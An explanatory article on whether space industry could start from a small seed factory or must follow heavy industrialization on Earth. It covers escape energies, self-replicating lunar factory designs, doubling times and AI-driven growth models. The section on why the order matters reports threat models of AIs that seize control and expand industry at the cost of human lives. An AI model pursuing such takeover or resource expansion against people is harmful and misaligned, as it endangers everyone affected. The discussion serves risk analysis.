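# Whether space industry must first be built up from Earth's industrial base

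## What the question asks, and the physics it rests on

Space industry means mining, power generation and manufacturing on the Moon, on asteroids or in open space. Apart from small experiments, none exists. Engineers have worked on how to build it since at least 1980, mostly with human customers in mind. People who study the risks of advanced AI worry about an AI that wanted far more energy and matter than humanity now uses. Such an AI would find most of it off the planet. They disagree about whether it could go and get these resources almost at once, with a small factory that expands itself, or would first have to industrialize Earth heavily.

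Energy is the clearest attraction of space. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and less than a billionth of that falls on Earth. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, infers in its essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that economic output could grow a billionfold once machines can collect the rest, provided raw materials do not run short.

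Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013) write in *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* that the solar system has billions of times the resources of a single planet. That is about right for sunlight, but for solid material it depends on what one counts. NASA's *Planetary Fact Sheet* gives the Moon a little over 1% of Earth's mass, and the whole asteroid belt has only a few percent of the Moon's. But more of the material in small bodies is accessible. Nearly all of Earth's mass lies far below the deepest mine, under a crust that people live on, whereas machines could dig through an asteroid from one side to the other.

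### Three claims in one phrase

The statement that space industry "must first be bootstrapped from Earth" can mean any of these:

- (a) The first machines must come from Earth.
- (b) The first machines must come from Earth, and today's industry, at roughly its present size, is enough to send them.
- (c) Earth's industry must first grow many times over.

The first machines for space industry must come from Earth, since there is nowhere else to get them. Even Metzger and colleagues, who are very optimistic about how fast lunar industry could grow, start with high-tech equipment built on Earth. The dispute is over whether Earth's existing industry can send enough equipment, or whether Earth must industrialize much further before large-scale industry is possible in space.

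Published estimates of how much hardware it would take to start a space industry are small. Metzger and colleagues model a lunar industry that gets going with 12 to 41 tonnes of hardware landed on the Moon over about 20 years, where 12 tonnes is for the slow version. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who wrote up a design from a NASA summer study, assumed 100 tonnes, which they compared very roughly to the cargo of four Apollo missions. If either figure is close, Earth's economy has been large enough for half a century to send such a factory, but nobody has built one. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and it leaves out the costs of developing the technology and of the people who would steer the robots from Earth.

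So the claim that today's industry is enough is about the industry's size. It is consistent with a good deal of invention beforehand and with continued help from Earth. In the same model, Earth keeps shipping electronics to the Moon for years, until the lunar plants can make their own.

People who claim that Earth's industry must grow first usually expect it to be able to grow quickly, through an industrial explosion. This is very fast growth in physical production once robots and AI do the work of building more robots and factories. The essay *The industrial explosion* divides it into three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and fully automatic factories copy themselves about once a year. The last stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that assemble things to the limits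 physics allows. An AI on the Earth-first path would use this kind of growth to expand industry on Earth by a large factor before building much in space, while one on the space-first path would send a small factory to space early and let most of the growth happen away from Earth.

The word "must" is also ambiguous here. It could mean that no other order is physically possible, or only that building on Earth for a while first is faster. An AI might be able to start with a few dozen tonnes of equipment on the Moon and still prefer Earth, where the mines, roads and power lines already exist. It could also do both, since launching 100 tonnes would hardly slow construction on Earth. Some people therefore treat the order as a choice and ask what that choice would mean giving up.

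### The gravity well

The depth of a gravity well is the energy needed to lift each kilogram of a mass away from a planet or moon. It can be calculated from escape speed, the lowest speed at which an object thrown upward would never fall back if there were no air. An object moving at speed v carries ½v² of kinetic energy per kilogram, so the depth of the well is ½v² when v is the escape speed.

The *Planetary Fact Sheet* lists an escape speed of 11.2 km/s for Earth and 2.4 km/s for the Moon. The kinetic energy needed to escape Earth is ½ × (11,200 m/s)², or about 63 million joules (63 MJ), per kilogram. For the Moon it is about 2.8 MJ per kilogram, using the more precise speed of 2.37 km/s implied by the mass and diameter in the same table. The Moon's escape speed is about a fifth of Earth's, but because energy rises with the square of speed, escaping the Moon takes only about 1/22 as much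 energy.

The 63 MJ needed per kilogram is only about 17 kilowatt-hours. A one-gigawatt power station generates enough to lift a 100-tonne factory clear of Earth in under two hours. Energy is therefore no obstacle to sending a small factory; the practical difficulty is that a rocket must also lift its own propellant, which multiplies the cost. Energy matters more at the scale of an entire economy. Freitas and Zachary took four billion tonnes as roughly one year's industrial output for all of humanity. Lifting that much off Earth would take 2.5 × 10²⁰ joules even with perfect efficiency, more than twice what the United States uses in a year. Lifting the same mass off the Moon would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ joules. Plans for very large industries in space therefore have the machines make most of their bulk from local rock.

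Cargo does not always need the full 63 MJ. The Geophysical Institute's *Escape Velocities* explains that a circular orbit requires only 0.71 times escape speed. Energy depends on the square of speed, and 0.71 squared is about a half, so reaching a low orbit takes about half the energy of leaving altogether. Landing on the Moon, however, also takes propellant. Cargo that falls toward the Moon from far away arrives at about 2.4 km/s, and because there is no air to slow it, a rocket has to cancel that speed before landing. Engineers call the total of all such changes of speed over a journey delta-v, measured in km/s, and it determines how much propellant a spacecraft needs.

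The lack of air helps when cargo leaves the Moon. A mass driver is an electromagnetic track that throws cargo off the Moon, or another airless body, without rocket propellant. Freitas and Zachary list lunar soil thrown into orbit this way among the things a lunar factory could supply. A mass driver would bring the energy needed to leave the Moon down toward the minimum of 2.8 MJ per kilogram, plus electrical losses. Launching cargo this way from Earth is far harder because of the thick air.

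### Factories that make factories

A seed factory is the first set of machines delivered to a site, from which a larger industry is meant to grow. The best-known design comes from the 1980 NASA summer study, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982). A 100-tonne seed lands on the Moon. In the version that Freitas and Zachary describe, robots put up a temporary solar array, level the ground and melt the soil into basalt slabs for a floor. They then unpack a chemical plant that extracts elements from lunar soil, a workshop that turns those elements into parts, and an assembly section that turns the parts into machines, all under a roof of solar cells. Setup takes a year. After that, the factory makes 100 tonnes of its own components each year and expands as a widening disk.

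The round numbers in this design are assumptions. Earlier mass estimates ranged from 15 to 107 tonnes for lunar factories that copied only part of themselves, and reached 433 tonnes for a seed meant for another star system. Freitas and Zachary picked a value in between that a former head of NASA had already used in public. They chose the one-year copying time in much the same way, and they present the design as a proof of principle.

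A self-replicating factory can make everything needed for another like itself from local material and energy. How hard that is depends heavily on what the factory starts with. John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded the theory in the 1940s and 1950s, imagined a machine afloat in a sea of spare parts. It picks out the parts on its list, joins them into a copy of itself, and then copies the list into the new machine. The logic works, but it assumes that someone has already made the parts. Freitas and Gilbreath include an even easier case, in which a robot "reproduces" in a trivial sense by pushing a fuse into a second robot that is otherwise finished. A factory on the Moon would start with only rock, sunlight and perhaps some ice.

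Closure is the share of a factory's parts, materials and energy that it can supply for itself. Freitas and Zachary also count information. A lunar factory with full closure in matter and energy still depends on Earth if it is controlled from there. Parts the factory cannot make must be imported, and the literature also calls these "vitamins". Computer chips are the standard example because they are light, necessary and very hard to make.

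A closure figure close to 100% can mislead when the factory is growing. If a factory makes 96% of its own mass, a second 100-tonne factory needs only 4 tonnes from Earth. But when the industry is adding a million tonnes a year, the same 4% is 40,000 tonnes a year. Unless closure improves, imports double as often as the industry does.

Doubling time is the time a set of machines takes to produce its own mass in new machines. If a factory of mass M₀ doubles every T years, its mass after t years is M₀ × 2^(t/T). Starting from 100 tonnes with a doubling time of one year, that gives 3,200 tonnes after five years, about 102,000 after ten and 819,000 after thirteen. The total passes a million tonnes during the fourteenth year. Most of the growth comes at the end, so such an industry would look negligible for about a decade.

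Small changes in T make a large difference. At two years per doubling, the same seed needs almost 27 years to reach a million tonnes. At six years, the most recent doubling time for the world's stock of robots according to *The industrial explosion*, it needs about 80. The doubling time also depends on how the machines share their work. Freitas and Zachary compare a scheme in which every factory builds its own copy with one in which all the factories work together on the next copy. When they work together, the first copy takes a year, the second half a year and the third a third of a year, and the doubling time drops to about eight months. On that schedule, they project that the factory would produce about a million tonnes a year after ten years and about four billion after eighteen.

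A common estimate of the doubling time for an automated economy on Earth is one year. Forethought estimates about a year for physical capital once AI can do all human work. Forethought's podcast episode *How fast is post AGI growth* reports a similar result, calculated from tables of what each industry buys from the others and assuming that labor is free. Both figures are calculations, and nobody has yet timed a factory that copies itself. Estimates based on an economy with ports, suppliers and spare parts may not apply to the Moon.

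The size of the seed has only a modest effect, because a 12-tonne seed is about three doublings behind a 100-tonne one. Growing Earth's industry a thousandfold before leaving takes ten doublings. If machines doubled as fast on the Moon as on Earth, a seed that landed at the start would also have grown a thousandfold by then. If they doubled half as fast, it would have grown 32-fold, and a large shipment from a much bigger Earth economy could easily overtake it. A good part of the disagreement therefore depends on how the two doubling times compare and how much of the Earth-built industry rockets could move.

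### Why the order matters to people

The engineers of 1980 saw it as an advantage that lunar factories could add to the world's production without drawing on Earth's limited energy and resources. This is more urgent for anyone worried about AI, because early growth on Earth would draw on the land, energy and materials that people live on. Ten doublings would mean about a thousand times as much industry on Earth.

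In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt lists industrial growth on Earth among the ways AIs that had seized control might kill people. Their industry could boil the oceans, consume the biosphere for energy and material, or remove people who were mildly in the way. The AIs could do this without hating humans, but only if keeping people alive required a bigger sacrifice than they would accept. The size of that sacrifice depends partly on whether industry has to grow on Earth. One reply to the post *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that sparing people would mean a delay of "more like a month than a year".

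Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disputes that people could die as a side effect of construction. He argues that humans would fight back, and that explosive industrialization could kill them incidentally only if they had lost all power almost instantly. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. Even if he is right, whether industry expands on Earth before space still affects what there would be to fight over. An AI that needed years of expansion across farmland and coastline would keep running into people, while one that needed a few dozen tonnes of cargo on the Moon might give them much less reason, or much less time, to resist. Leaving early would not make Earth permanently safe, because an industry that had grown large in space could come back for the planet later.

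The order also affects who ends up in charge, including among humans. Forethought argues that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by taking the solar system's resources while the lead lasted. The essay leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources. If today's industry is enough to send a seed, that opportunity could come soon after the machines exist. If Earth's industry has to grow many times over first, rivals would have that whole period to notice and respond.

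## The case for building on Earth first

Earth already has most of what a growing industry needs, including mines, power grids, ports, and factories that make machines. People who expect industry to grow on Earth first argue that its early doublings will happen here because the nearest resources are the easiest to reach. They grant that an AI would find space travel easier than humans do, but argue that it would also find everything else easier, including mining the oceans and covering whole regions with solar panels. They therefore see no reason for it to go to space for material it could get on Earth.

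One participant in an online debate about AI risk supports this with a comparison to humanity. Everyone agrees, the participant says, that the asteroid belt holds far more resources than Earth, yet people dig strip mines in Australia and leave the asteroids alone. (The belt has less mass than Earth, though more of its material is accessible.) A commenter on the forum post *Are we too confident about unaligned AGI killing off* expects an AI to start taking Earth apart immediately "because it's right here".

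The Australian comparison settles little by itself, because humans have no machines that could mine an asteroid. The comparison depends on how AI would change the cost of an asteroid mine relative to an Australian one. If AI made both ten times cheaper, the Australian mine would keep its advantage. There is some reason to expect a bigger saving in space, where any human worker needs an air supply and transport home, but nobody in the debate estimates how much bigger.

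The forum argument also claims that by the time Earth's deposits are so depleted that space is cheaper, too little will remain for people to live on. Earth's nearness alone does not establish this, because a mining company moves to a new site when the next tonne from the old one costs more than a tonne from the new one. That point could come while most of Earth is still intact.

Distance costs time as well as fuel, though, and time is expensive in an economy that grows quickly. If machines double every year, a machine that spends three years traveling to an asteroid gives up three doublings, so it has to be eight times as useful on arrival as it would have been at home. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, studies the effect of delays in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* (2026). In his simplest model, machines produce new machines at a constant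 rate a, but each new machine enters service only after a delay τ. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a · e^(−gτ)

Suppose a is 0.8 per year. Without any delay, the stock of machines doubles in about ten months. With a three-year delay, it takes about 27 months. Machines that were twice as productive would cut the doubling time to about five months without the delay, but only to about 19 months with it. Long delays therefore slow the fastest-growing economies most. This counts heavily against distant asteroids and much less against the Moon, which is only days away. A lunar factory that ran on local rock would wait only for its imported parts.

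### What Earth offers a factory

Concentrated ore would probably be the hardest of Earth's advantages to reproduce elsewhere. Hot water moving through Earth's crust has dissolved metals over long periods and left them in rich deposits. The Moon has had almost no water to do this, so a lunar mine would mostly dig ordinary rock.

The difference is very large for scarce metals. Binder explains why in an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), using an argument Skinner made in 1976. Where copper makes up more than about 0.1% of the rock, it forms grains of its own minerals, which a mill can separate after crushing. Below that level, the copper atoms are scattered inside common silicates, and extracting them requires breaking down the rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder had heavy AI assistance with the appendix and calls it less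 polished than his main text, so its exact figures deserve some caution. One reader replied with a quick calculation that producing today's quantities of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy.

Iron, aluminum, silicon, magnesium and titanium have no such barrier, because ordinary rock contains a lot of them. They could supply most of the mass of a factory on the Moon. Aluminum can also replace copper in most wiring. For the same current, an aluminum conductor needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area but weighs half as much. Earth's ore advantage therefore matters mainly for electronics, special alloys and other things that weigh little and are hard to do without.

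On Earth, air and water carry heat away easily. In a vacuum, a machine has to radiate its heat or pass it into the ground. An ideal radiator panel at 27 °C gives off about 460 watts per square meter from each face, so a plant producing one megawatt of waste heat would need about 1,100 square meters of two-sided panel, even in full shade. Hotter panels can be much smaller, but many machines and almost all electronics have to stay cool.

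Chemical processing is also easier on Earth. Steelmakers use carbon to strip oxygen from iron ore, and chemical plants use water as a solvent and a source of hydrogen. Lunar rock contains plenty of oxygen, bound in minerals, but very little carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen. A lunar plant would need to recycle these scarce elements, bring them from Earth, or mine whatever ice lies near the poles.

Factories on Earth can also draw on a wide range of suppliers. The US government's accounts of what industries buy from one another divide the economy into about 400 industries. If a bearing breaks, a factory in Ohio orders a new one, whereas a seed factory on the Moon must carry a spare, make one, or wait for a delivery.

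The largest advantage of building on Earth may be that its industry already exists. By Freitas and Zachary's figures, humanity produces about 40 million times as much in a year as their lunar factory would in its first productive year. Matching Earth's current output would take about 25 doublings, so a seed factory that landed tomorrow would need about 25 years at one doubling per year, or 18 years on their faster schedule. An AI that wanted more computers or power stations within five years would get almost nothing from the Moon. This is a strong reason to expect any AI in a hurry to build heavily on Earth, whatever it also does in space.

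### How fast Earth's industry could grow

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who set out the three stages of growth in *The industrial explosion* (2025), estimate each one separately.

They base the tenfold gain they expect from AI-directed human labor partly on the gap between average manual workers and the best ones at similar tasks, which they put at perhaps two- to sixfold. AI instructions could close much of this gap. They also count gains from better-run firms and from people moving into physical work once AI does their office jobs, but say they are unsure how large these would be. Whatever its size, the total gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

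Fully automatic factories could keep growing, and Davidson and Hadshar expect their yearly doubling to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. They guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled, based on how many doublings of production it took to halve costs in other industries.

With this kind of acceleration, if the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, ten doublings take less than five and a half years, compared with ten years at a constant rate. If nothing interfered, the number of doublings would become infinite within six years, so some physical limit must stop the process well before then.

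Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate growth in the nanotechnology stage. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks, so they conclude that advanced machines might double in days or weeks. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss weekly doublings, and the natural resources that would limit them, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. The animals prove that small things with brains can copy themselves quickly from food, but not that anything can copy a chip plant quickly from rock. If such machines did exist, they would weaken the case for building on Earth first, because 25 weekly doublings take only about six months, and in that time a tiny seed in space could grow to match today's whole economy.

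Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses a more detailed argument to arrive at roughly yearly doubling. He assumes AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and no other new technology. The limit on growth is then how fast factories and machines can produce more factories and machines.

To calculate this he uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points. Binder takes the US tables for 2017 and combines them with records of the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how fast these wear out. If all output goes back into growth, the tables have to balance:

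x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists how much each industry produces, and g is the growth rate. A gives the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment and buildings it must own. Von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. This maximum is the only value of g that allows every industry to keep producing and growing in step.

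Suppose an economy has a single industry. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement parts, and takes a dollar's worth of machinery to produce. That leaves 50 cents a year for new machinery, so the stock of machinery grows at a rate of 0.5 per year and doubles in about 17 months. Binder's calculation does the same for about 400 industries at once.

Replacing workers with robots makes little difference to the answer. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labor at $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. The computing hardware pays for itself even faster if Binder's central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain is right, though that estimate could be off by a factor of a hundred or more. Even in his pessimistic case, where robot bodies cost ten times as much and the work takes ten times as much computing,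 the economy doubles in just over two years with its plants running as they do today.

Allowing for construction delays and poorer mines, Binder estimates a doubling time of 1.2 years if plants run at emergency levels, and nine months if every plant runs every hour of the week. People would presumably consume some of the output, and with the savings rates he uses as an illustration, the doubling times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years. His simplified version of the calculation for 18 developed countries gives similar results.

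These rates describe an economy already reorganized for growth, with far more machinery and metal production than today's and far fewer shops and offices. Today's economy would take time to reach that state. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* (2026), Binder starts with the present US economy, fully automated, and models the fastest growth possible without lowering anyone's living standards. Machinery and metals double within months, because today's output is so small compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy is the slowest of the important sectors. If half of all output goes to investment and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy production doubles after 4.3 years and again after another 2.3.

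Production methods could also change. Today's factories include offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments, and they use durable, expensive machines to save on wages. With cheap robots, factories would not need those facilities, and cheaper machines that wear out sooner would be a better investment. A machine built to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a negligible part of an economy that had grown a billionfold. Binder's model also includes old production methods as options, such as a 1947 steel mill that employs more workers and ties up less capital. With changes like these, he estimates a doubling every four to eight months without new inventions.

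Binder and *The industrial explosion* agree on about a year, but both estimate only what would be possible if AI and robots could do essentially all the work. A reader who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on another forum commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right. For the choice between Earth and space, the estimates mostly show what Earth could offer an AI that was able to push ahead with building.

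### Mines, permits and chips

Binder argues that even if mines struggled to keep up and their costs rose sharply, the rest of the economy would slow little, because mining is only about 1% of US output. Known iron ore reserves are about 190 billion tonnes, and about 2.5 billion tonnes are mined each year. Copper supply is tighter. Miners worked ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and work ore with about 0.5% today. In an economy ten times the present size, the marginal ore would contain about 0.15% copper, close to the grade below which extraction becomes vastly harder, and copper mines would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of metal.

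Oil would run short much earlier. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. Expanding the economy fivefold would take at least 2,500 billion, more than remains. Coal could last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. At today's costs, an economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

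These replies are convincing for the first few doublings. But the resource figures stop at a tenfold increase in the economy, and ten doublings would multiply it by 1,024. Binder expects new technology to have changed everything by then, and he may be right, but the argument then depends on inventions that nobody can describe yet. Earth's ore advantage also fades, because once the good copper deposits are gone, miners on Earth will have to mine ordinary rock, as miners on the Moon would from the start.

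Another objection is that power lines and mines can wait years for permits. Binder thinks regulation would slow the growth without stopping it, because if one US state banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighboring state, and a country that refused them would fall behind one that didn't. His faster estimates, though, assume that AI eliminates regulatory delays and leaves only physical ones, such as the time concrete takes to harden. In its summary of an interview with him, Forethought says the yearly doubling would hold even under heavy regulation. That may be true of rules that add months to each project, but not of an effective ban. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine arguments against this kind of growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but it lists the intensity of regulation and physical bottlenecks in production among the open questions.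 It concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

Permits matter less to the order in which an AI would build, because an AI that had already taken control would not need them, and one that still answered to governments would need them for its rockets as well as its mines.

Advanced chips could be a tighter bottleneck, because chip plants are extremely complicated and slow to build. The reader who raised the issue with Binder thought chips were unlikely to prevent fairly fast growth, though a later comment in the same exchange called it very plausible that they would be the bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling rather than the first. Binder answers that chips are a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, so investors could make up for slow construction by starting more plants at once, but he says he hasn't looked into it in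 detail. More money does not always speed up a scarce and intricate process, so this objection seems to deserve more weight than the one about mines. But a chip bottleneck would also slow space industry for as long as factories there depended on chips from Earth.

Some work might also resist automation. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticizes the theory behind some other forecasts, in which output rises in proportion to capital without diminishing returns. Binder avoids part of this debate because he assumes no research. In his basic calculation, he still assumes that the thousandth factory costs as much to build as the first, an assumption he relaxes mainly for mining.

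### When waiting would pay

The growth estimates matter to the order only in comparison with growth in space. A simple calculation, which comes from none of these authors, shows how. Let T_E be the doubling time on Earth and T_S the doubling time in space, both constant. A seed of mass s that leaves immediately reaches a mass K after

T_S × log₂(K/s) years.

Alternatively, the AI could let Earth's industry double n times and then send a seed 2ⁿ times as large. The total time is then

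n × T_E + T_S × (log₂(K/s) − n) years.

The second path is faster by n × (T_S − T_E) years, so waiting saves time only if industry doubles faster on Earth than in space. The sizes of the seed and the goal don't affect the comparison.

For example, growing an industrial seed of 100 tonnes to one billion tonnes, a ten-million-fold increase, takes about 23.3 doublings. The space-first path does all of them in space, while the Earth-first path does the first ten on Earth. If industry doubles every year on Earth and every two years in space, the space-first path takes about 46.5 years and the Earth-first path 36.5. If those doubling times are swapped, the space-first path takes about 23 years and the Earth-first path 33. If the doubling times are equal, both paths take the same time. Designers have claimed doubling times of a year or less for lunar factories, so neither ordering is absurd.

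Earth's slow start reduces the gain from waiting. In Binder's model of the transition, with plants running as they do today, energy production takes 7.7 years to grow eightfold, which is three doublings. At the steady rate for that case, seven more doublings would take about another nine years. Ten doublings on Earth would therefore take about 17 years, and the Earth-first path would be only three years faster, instead of ten. This correction is probably too large, because machinery grows sooner than energy and a seed factory consists largely of machinery.

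The calculation also treats the two paths as alternatives, but an AI could follow both. In the case that favors Earth, a 100-tonne seed sent at the start would have grown to 3,200 tonnes by the time the 102,400-tonne shipment left. Combining them would bring the goal forward by about a month. That gain is small, but so is the cost of one small launch, and the AI could use the early seed to measure how fast machines actually double on the Moon. In the case that favors space, the early seed would have grown to about 105 million tonnes after 20 years, and the shipment from Earth would add very little.

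Binder similarly calculates that if investors put 13% of the US economy's output into a self-expanding robot sector, total output doubles in about five years, and if they put in only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Cutting the initial investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only about seven years, because exponential growth makes up for a small start. Exponential growth helps a small seed in space in the same way.

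The assumption most likely to fail is that a bigger Earth economy can send a proportionally bigger seed. On Freitas and Zachary's figure, a shipment of 102,400 tonnes is about one part in 40,000 of humanity's yearly output, so Earth already produces more than enough raw material. An AI would be waiting for more rockets and better machines to put in them. If launch capacity grew only 32-fold while the rest of industry grew 1,024-fold, the Earth-first path would take 46.5 years in the favorable case and lose its whole advantage.

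Taken literally, the formula implies that the AI should delay building industry in space for as long as industry doubles faster on Earth, until it has built everything on Earth and only has to ship it. But materials, land and eventually waste heat from industry limit growth on Earth. If Earth's industry stopped growing at ten times today's size, it would double only a little more than three times. With doubling times of one year on Earth and two in space, waiting would then save about three years out of 46.

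## The case for starting in space with a small seed

A factory on the Moon would have room to spread and no neighbors, so it could keep growing after industry on Earth ran short of land. Supporters of the space-first path add that the factory could start very small, since most of the growth comes in the last few doublings.

Space industry looked much harder in older plans because they relied on human workers. The physicist Gerard O'Neill estimated in the 1980s that a colony in orbit would need more than 10,000 inhabitants to pay for itself. In the 1990s the engineer Robert Zubrin argued that colonies on the Moon or in the asteroid belt were impractical, partly because growing food there would take so much energy. Metzger and colleagues reply that neither man considered robot workers, which need no food and can tolerate very long journeys. Metzger's team wants industry to move from the Moon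 to the asteroids as soon as it can, because they expect the belt to offer far more accessible material and the Moon's polar ice is limited. An AI would likewise need no food, though it would need power, cooling and spare parts wherever it went.

### Six thousand years or twenty

The best-known argument for self-copying factories comes from a workshop that NASA's advisory council held at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in June 1979. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes how one working group blamed the high cost of large space projects on the need to carry finished machinery up from Earth. To test the alternative, the group considered making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon for satellites generating 500 gigawatts. It assumed a payload of 100 tonnes and an initial investment of $1 billion. It estimated that a plant that made only solar cells would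 take 6,000 years, while one that could also copy itself would take less than 20.

The shorter time is easy to check. A plant that needs 6,000 years to make a million tonnes makes about 167 tonnes a year. After twelve doublings there would be 4,096 such plants, which could make a million tonnes in a year and a half. Even at 18 months per doubling, the doublings and the production together would take under 20 years.

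The 6,000 years are a less useful baseline because nobody would send a single ordinary plant and wait. Three hundred ordinary plants could also finish in 20 years, but they would weigh 30,000 tonnes, so the main benefit of self-copying is that it reduces the cargo that must be sent.

Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, promoted the idea in a speech that September and credited it to the physicist Freeman Dyson. He said that 100 tonnes of machinery on the Moon could grow in 20 years into an industry able to make 20 billion pounds (about nine million tonnes) of aluminum a year. He believed that the technology already existed and that engineers could develop the machines in about a decade.

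NASA then paid for the 1980 summer study, which it ran with the American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE). The study lasted ten weeks and cost under $1 million. According to Freitas and Merkle, its leaders had quietly decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems, but Frosch came in the third week and insisted that someone look at them. Four participants, including Freitas, formed a new team to do so. The design that people still cite is therefore the work of a few people over one summer, which helps explain why so many of its numbers are round.

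### The hundred-tonne factory

Freitas and Zachary divide the seed into eight subsystems. Three of them work outside the factory:

- Radio beacons on a grid tell the robots where they are.
- Five paving robots lay the basalt floor, using focused sunlight to melt the soil.
- Mining robots, which resemble front loaders, dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and haul in the soil. They dump the waste along the pit's inner edge, where the pavers can later cover it so that the factory can expand.

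The other five make up the factory itself. A chemical section separates the minerals in an electric field and treats them with hydrofluoric acid to extract the elements. A fabrication section casts parts in molds, finishes the precise ones with lasers, and makes electronics. An assembly section stores the parts, joins them into machines, and sends the machines to the factory's edge by mobile robot. A central computer, partly buried to protect it from radiation, coordinates the work. Solar cells on a light frame three or four meters above the floor supply power.

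A survey from orbit comes first. During the year of setup after landing, the robots choose the exact site and place the first three beacons before paving. They then move the computer onto the finished floor and add the factory sections, starting with chemistry. Copying begins in the second year. Freitas and Zachary suggest letting the factory grow until it can meet demand before switching it to useful products.

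The first factory would be 120 meters across and would need about 1.7 megawatts of power, though estimates range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. A disk that size receives about 15 megawatts of sunlight when the Sun is overhead, so solar cells that are 11% efficient could supply 1.7 megawatts, at least around lunar noon. To supply 11.5 megawatts, they would have to convert three quarters of the sunlight, which no existing solar cell can do. A factory that needed that much power would therefore need a much larger roof, which would add to the mass it had to copy.

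Storing a complete description of the seed is a smaller problem than it was in 1981. The description takes 272 billion bits, or about 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory stick.

The seed could not shrink much without a new design. The smallest practical acid plant weighs about a tonne, and the factory needs two plants of 1.25 tonnes each. Several other subsystems are also close to the smallest size at which they work efficiently.

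Growth creates a different problem, because the factory gets its soil from its edge. When it makes a million tonnes a year, it will be 10,000 times its original size but only 100 times as wide, so each meter of edge will have to supply 100 times as much soil. At four billion tonnes a year, the disk would be about 760 kilometers across. Freitas and Zachary warn that the inner parts of an expanding factory could run short of material, and suggest that it could rearrange itself or open transport routes. It could also send copies to distant sites. Any of these might work, but they require transport that the compact disk was meant to avoid, which would probably lengthen the doubling time.

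The team proposed to test the idea in steps, starting with a robot that would assemble another robot from ready-made sections. Later robots would start from smaller parts and eventually build the machines that make those parts. NASA's new leadership declined to fund this in 1981, and two years later Frosch knew of nobody who was working on it seriously. The lack of such a factory is therefore only weak evidence that one would fail. But some engineers were skeptical of the project itself. According to a colleague quoted by Freitas and Merkle, robotics managers said self-replication was too difficult, would take too long and was unnecessary for their missions.

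### Starting with twelve tonnes

Metzger and colleagues reduce the cargo by not requiring the first factory to copy itself. Machines from Earth build a second generation that is larger, but cruder because it uses poor alloys made from lunar soil. Each later generation improves on the one before, while Earth supplies the parts that are still too difficult to make in space. Metzger's team compares this to starting with the machines of the 1700s and working forward to the present within a few decades. Progress should be faster this time because most of the technology has already been invented.

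The first set of equipment that Metzger and colleagues describe weighs 7.7 tonnes, including two tonnes for storing and distributing power. The rest is five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. The set uses 64 kilowatts and turns 20 kilograms of soil an hour into 4 kilograms of parts. Near the lunar poles, where some high ground is in sunlight for most of the month, it could run about 70% of the time and make roughly 25 tonnes of parts a year. The second-generation machines weigh 2.5 times as much, so one set would need about nine months to make the parts for its successor.

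The later generations gradually replace imports:

| Generation | What it adds on the Moon | What Earth still sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude metals, ceramics, solar cells | All the machines |
| 2 | Larger output from heavier, cruder machines | Robots and boxed electronics |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber, the simplest electronic parts | Robots and boxed electronics |
| 3 | Circuit boards, robot frames, 80 tonnes of construction equipment | Chips, motors, cameras, sensors |
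| 4 | Dust-free laboratories and machines for making chips | About 5% of electronics |
| 5 | Chips, whole robots, ships for the asteroid belt | About 1% of electronics |
| 6 | Everything | Nothing |

At first, people on Earth control the robots. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to go to the Moon and back, so the operator works in a virtual copy of the site and the robot imitates the operator's movements. By the end, the robots have to learn from success and failure on their own, but they don't need to reason as humans do.

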